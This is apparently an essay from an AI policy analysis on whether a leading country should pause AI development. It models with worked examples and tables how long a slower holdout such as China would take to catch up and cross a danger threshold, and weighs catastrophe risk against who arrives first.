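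Plan A would let each country destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with it. If America cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return, along with factories and robots that might by then make up most of its economy. It would go ahead only if it still believed that holding back meant an unacceptable risk of AI taking over. A new president might not believe this, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

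Forethought leans towards doing the opposite at first, halting the construction of chips and data centres while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy what they had already built. The drawback is that software spreads to secret projects more easily than chips do. The approach also suits an agreement better than a pause by one country. A leader that stopped installing chips while the holdout continued would have less hardware that could fuel a sudden jump in capability, but it would also give up the compute it was counting on to recover its lead.

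## What a catch-up estimate means under each view

Most published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI concern the raw lead. Epoch AI, a research group, compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reach the same score on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), House committee testimony published by the think tank Brookings, puts the gap at "several months or more".

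The gap also depends on the skill. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American models at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. But UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. A later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October and scored 162 on Epoch AI's index. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that an American model had first passed that score six months earlier.

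Some estimates give the gap in scores rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, but converting that to months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been eight points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. The frontier had earlier been rising at 14 points a year on Epoch AI's measure. At that rate eight points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier has probably sped up since.

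None of these is an estimate of catch-up time. AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months and says China would need about a year to close it. These figures imply that China would progress at between a third and two-thirds of America's speed while catching up.

### A worked example

Let L be the size of the lead when the leader stops, and D the distance from that point to the danger threshold. Both are in months of the leader's full-speed progress, so a D of 12 means the leader would cross the threshold in a year if it carried on. Let s be the holdout's speed as a fraction of the leader's full speed.

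In this example, L = 6, D = 12 and s = 0.5. The values of L and s are in the middle of the ranges implied by AI Futures Project's figures, while D is invented. The example also assumes that the holdout keeps the same speed throughout, and that the leader returns to full speed as soon as it resumes.

The holdout has six months of the leader's progress to make up at half the leader's speed, so its catch-up time is

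L ÷ s = 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months

If the leader never resumes, the holdout goes on to cross the threshold after

(L + D) ÷ s = 18 ÷ 0.5 = 36 months

Without a pause, the leader would have crossed in month 12. An endless pause therefore delays the first arrival by 24 months.

The leader can get almost exactly the same delay and still cross first. It has 12 months of work left, so if it resumes just before month 24, it will cross just before the holdout does in month 36. The longest pause that leaves the leader first is

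(L + D) ÷ s − D = 36 − 12 = 24 months

This is also the greatest delay that any unilateral pause can bring, because the holdout arrives in month 36 whatever the leader does.

The next table repeats the calculation for a leader that stops closer to the threshold, and for a holdout that progresses as fast as the leader would. The lead is six months in every row. If D is 0, the leader has stopped at the threshold and would cross it as soon as development resumed.

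| Holdout's speed (s) | Distance to threshold (D) | Catch-up time | First arrival if the leader never resumes | Longest pause that leaves the leader first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 months | Month 36 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | Month 16 | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12 months | Month 12 | 12 months |
| 1 | 12 | 6 months | Month 18 | 6 months |
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | Month 8 | 6 months |
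| 1 | 0 | 6 months | Month 6 | 6 months |

Another way to write the longest pause explains the pattern:

L ÷ s + D × (1 ÷ s − 1)

The leader can pause for the catch-up time plus the extra time it has because it covers the remaining distance to the threshold faster than the holdout. If the leader and the holdout are equally fast, there is no extra time, and the leader can pause only for the catch-up time, wherever the threshold is.

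### Falling behind and still crossing first

A leader that pauses for more than 12 months in the main example will fall behind, but it will not necessarily lose the race to the threshold. This is what happens with pauses of different lengths:

| Length of pause | Leader's position when it resumes | Time the leader spends behind before the first arrival | First arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | Month 12, leader |
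| 6 months | 3 months ahead | None | Month 18, leader |
| 12 months | Level | None | Month 24, leader |
| 18 months | 3 months behind | 12 months | Month 30, leader |
| 24 months | 6 months behind | 24 months | Month 36, both together |
| 30 months | 9 months behind | 24 months | Month 36, holdout |

For pauses of up to 24 months, each extra month delays the first arrival by a month. Someone who cares only about when the first country arrives and someone who cares only about which country arrives first can therefore both support a pause of just under 24 months. If the leader pauses for longer than 24 months, the holdout arrives first and the date of the first arrival stays the same.

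Someone who thinks it is dangerous to lose the lead even briefly, as Prasad and Welch do, will want a shorter pause, of at most 12 months and probably less, since they would want to keep some of the lead. Short pauses use up little of it. Abu Baker argues that America could slow down for about a month without risking its lead, and in the example even a complete halt for a month would only reduce the lead from 6 months to 5.5.

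Once the leader has fallen behind, each further month of pause costs it more than a month in second place, because it still has to catch up after it resumes. The cost is

1 ÷ (1 − s)

months behind for each extra month of delay. That is two months if the holdout goes at half the leader's speed, and five if it goes at 80%.

The leader might lose less if it could copy from the country that had overtaken it. Chan notes that many Chinese companies publish their models' weights and detailed technical reports. American companies could use these to catch up faster if the Chinese companies kept publishing once they were ahead.

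The opposite could happen if better AI made research much faster, as Brose warns. An overtaken leader would then be slower than the holdout, so it would have to resume before the holdout caught up. If s were 1.2, the holdout would catch up in month 5 and cross the threshold in month 15, so a leader with 12 months of work left could pause for only three months. Whether the leader can safely let itself be overtaken therefore depends on which country would be faster afterwards.

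### When the threshold is close

If the leader stops at the threshold for dangerous AI, an estimate that China would catch up in a year is also an estimate that dangerous AI is a year away, and people on both sides should treat it as a deadline. If the leader stops 12 months short of the threshold, the same estimate implies that China would take two years to cross it.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In August 2026, the median forecasts of AI Futures Project's staff for AI that fully automates coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. In the project's illustration, AI that outperforms top experts comes 18 months later if development continues at full speed. If the threshold is between these two milestones, D could be anything from a few months to more than five years. The staff also disagree about whether to start slowing down aggressively now, partly because their forecasts differ.

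A leader that wants to cross the threshold first but is unsure where it is has reason to pause for less time than its best guess allows. Suppose it believes D is 12 and plans to pause for 24 months, but D is really 2. The holdout crosses in month 16, while the leader is still waiting. A pause of just under 12 months would have kept the leader first in either case. As long as the holdout is slower than the leader, the catch-up time is the longest pause that keeps the leader first wherever the threshold is. So AI Futures Project's remark that a domestic slowdown can gain at most a year or so is about right for a leader that does not know where the threshold is, even though a longer delay may be possible.

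If the leader resumes as soon as the holdout catches up, pausing at once and pausing 10 months later delay the first arrival by the same amount, as in the earlier comparison. But if the leader is willing to fall behind, it can delay the first arrival to month 36 by pausing at once, and only to month 26 by pausing later, even if its lead is still six months by then.

An early pause therefore has an advantage for someone who cares only about the date, because the holdout has to make more of the progress without a leader to copy. With a later pause, the leader can spend less time behind, but AI Futures Project warns that a leader that plans to pause later may never do it. The government might change its mind, or people might not all agree that AI had reached the planned stopping point until it had passed a more dangerous one.

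### The holdout's speed

Estimates of the raw lead are fairly close. Epoch AI's average is seven months, and CAISI's estimate is eight. In the main example, using eight months instead of seven would add two months to both the catch-up time and the longest pause. Uncertainty about the holdout's speed matters much more than uncertainty about the lead.

The same 12-month catch-up time can allow pauses of different lengths, depending on s. In AI Futures Project's range, China needs a year to make up four to eight months of progress, so s is between one-third and two-thirds. If the threshold were 12 months away for America and America paused indefinitely, China would reach it in month 48 at the low end of that range and month 30 at the high end. The longest pause that left America first would therefore be 36 months at the low end and 18 at the high end.

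Parrack's estimate of research speeds puts s at about 0.53, close to the value in the example. China could raise its speed by concentrating its chips. In a 2025 scenario, AI Futures Project imagined a single Chinese project with 10% of the world's advanced AI chips and a leading American one with 15 to 20%. By the square-root rule used earlier, s would be about 0.7 to 0.8. At 0.75, the catch-up time in the example would fall to eight months and the longest pause to 12 months. America had only about five times China's compute in that scenario, so s would probably be lower if Parrack's nine-to-one ratio is right.

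China is less likely to make up for a chip shortage with more researchers. AI Futures Project estimated that even a thousand times as much research talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, would make progress only about 25 times faster, because experiments need compute. An advantage of two to four times in human talent would therefore raise s only a little.

The holdout may also slow down once it has caught up, because it has nothing left to copy, as in Gan's formula. Suppose it moves at half the leader's speed until month 12 and at a quarter of that speed afterwards. It then needs another 48 months and reaches the threshold in month 60, so the leader could pause for 48 months and still cross first. The catch-up time is still 12 months. Estimating when a holdout would become dangerous therefore requires knowing how fast it could go by itself, as well as when it would catch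 up.

There is some reason to expect such a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chan also says Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in reaching AGI. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Chan thinks distillation only partly explains Chinese progress, since Chinese researchers have made innovations of their own.

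Policy could speed the holdout up or slow it down. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Chan agrees that export controls slow China in the near term, but thinks they may speed up its chipmaking in the medium and long term. This is another reason not to assume that a holdout would stay at half speed through a pause of several years.

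If the holdout stole the leader's best model on the first day, any pause would let the holdout overtake the leader, but some pauses would still be useful. With D at 12 and s at 0.5, the leader could pause for up to 12 months and still cross the threshold first, though with D at 2 it could pause for only two months.

### Putting both views on one scale

Two people can agree on all these dates and still disagree about the pause, because they differ about how safe each arrival would be or how much it matters who wins. One way to combine these questions is to give a catastrophe a value of 0 and a safe victory by the leader a value of 1. Then let

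- a be the chance of catastrophe if the leader arrives first with no pause,
- c be the chance of catastrophe if the holdout arrives first after an endless pause, and
- v be the value of a safe victory by the holdout.

An endless pause is better than no pause if

(1 − c) × v > 1 − a, which means v > (1 − a) ÷ (1 − c)

On a strict absolute view, v is 1, so the pause is better whenever c is lower than a. On a strict relative view, v is close to zero, and an endless pause is almost never better. Most people probably hold a view somewhere in between, and for them whether the pause is better depends on the risks.

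Suppose a is 0.5 and c is 0.4, perhaps because the extra time has helped researchers. These values, like the others in this comparison, are illustrative. The endless pause is then better if v is above 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Someone who values a safe Chinese victory at 90% of a safe American one should favour the pause, while someone who values it at 70% should not.

If a is instead 0.95 and c is 0.90, the pause lowers the risk by only five percentage points, half as much as before, but v has to exceed only 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5. The threshold is lower because the pause doubles the chance of survival, from 5% to 10%, whereas in the first case it raised the chance by only a fifth, from 50% to 60%. Someone who expects a catastrophe with or without a pause can therefore strongly prefer an American victory and still favour a pause that lets China arrive first.

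The comparison is sensitive to c. If the holdout's carelessness raised c to 0.6 while a stayed at 0.5, v would have to exceed 1.25 to favour an endless pause, so nobody who preferred the leader to win would favour one. The evidence about American and Chinese safety practices is too weak to rule out either value of c.

### A pause that ends

The leader could pause for just under 24 months and then cross first, and this is usually a better alternative to an endless pause than no pause is. Let b be the chance of catastrophe if the leader takes this shorter pause. It is better than no pause whenever b is lower than a. The value of a holdout's victory does not matter here, because the holdout does not win.

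The endless pause is better than the temporary one only if

(1 − c) × v > 1 − b

If b and c are both 0.4, the endless pause is preferable only if v is above 1. So even someone who thought the two countries' victories equally good would have no reason to prefer it, unless they expected the holdout to arrive more safely than the leader, for example because the leader would hurry too much after resuming.

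Falling behind during the temporary pause may itself do harm. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.4, the pause is worth it as long as the loss from two years in second place is less than 0.1 of the value of a safe victory. A 12-month pause avoids that loss. If the shorter pause lowered the risk half as much, to 0.45, the leader should extend it to almost 24 months only if the loss from being behind would be less than 0.05. People who worry mainly about deterrence may think the loss is larger than that, and people who worry mainly about losing control may think it is close to zero.

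Waiting also postpones the benefits of AI, such as the cures Amodei hopes for. If a two-year delay made a safe victory worth 2% less, the pause would have to reduce the risk from 50% to just under 49% to be worthwhile, ignoring any disadvantage of being behind. That is a small reduction for two years of safety research, but it would be harder to achieve if companies spent the time only serving customers.

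The calculation so far assumes that the holdout keeps going whatever the leader does. But AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to develop safely. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an endless pause persuades the holdout to stop, and that stopping together leads to an outcome as good as a safe victory by the leader. With a at 0.5 and c at 0.4, the pause is then better than no pause if

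0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × v > 0.5

so v has to exceed about 0.63 instead of 0.83. This is generous to the pause, because an agreement to stop could break down. A temporary pause might also persuade the holdout, and it would commit the leader to less if it failed.

All these comparisons include only the risk up to the first arrival. If the danger continues afterwards, as it does in some of Gan's simulations, the leader's safe victory is worth less than it seems.

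### If catching up took twice as long

Suppose new evidence showed that the holdout would need 24 months to catch up instead of 12. The effect on the other figures depends on why the estimate changed. If the leader is further ahead than people thought, with L at 12 and s still at 0.5, an endless pause delays the first arrival to month 48, and the leader can pause for 36 months and still cross first. If the holdout is slower than people thought, with L still at 6 and s at 0.25, the first arrival moves to month 72, and the leader can pause for 60 months. The slower speed makes more difference because it also affects how long the holdout takes to get from the leader's stopping point to the threshold. If the leader had stopped at the threshold, both figures would be 24 months in either case.

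The restrictions in Anthropic's plan are meant to lengthen the American lead, but they would probably also slow a holdout after America stopped. If the plan worked, America could pause for much longer.

The table below uses the worked example with D at 12. In cells with two figures, the first is for a longer lead and the second is for a slower holdout.

| View | What changes if catch-up time doubles from 12 to 24 months | Which other number matters more |
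|---|---|---|
| Absolute view | An endless pause delays the first arrival to month 48 or 72 instead of month 36 | The distance to the threshold (D), because the holdout is not dangerous until it has covered that too |
| Relative view, for someone who wants the leader to cross the threshold first | The leader can pause for 36 or 60 months instead of 24 and still cross first | The holdout's speed after it draws level (s), or the value of its safe victory (v) if the leader might never resume |
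| Relative view, for someone who wants the leader to be ahead at all times | The leader can pause for 24 months instead of 12 without falling behind | The cost of each month spent behind |
| Spending the lead on safety | The leader has 12 or 36 more months for research and negotiation before it must resume to cross first | How much the extra time lowers the risk (a − b) |
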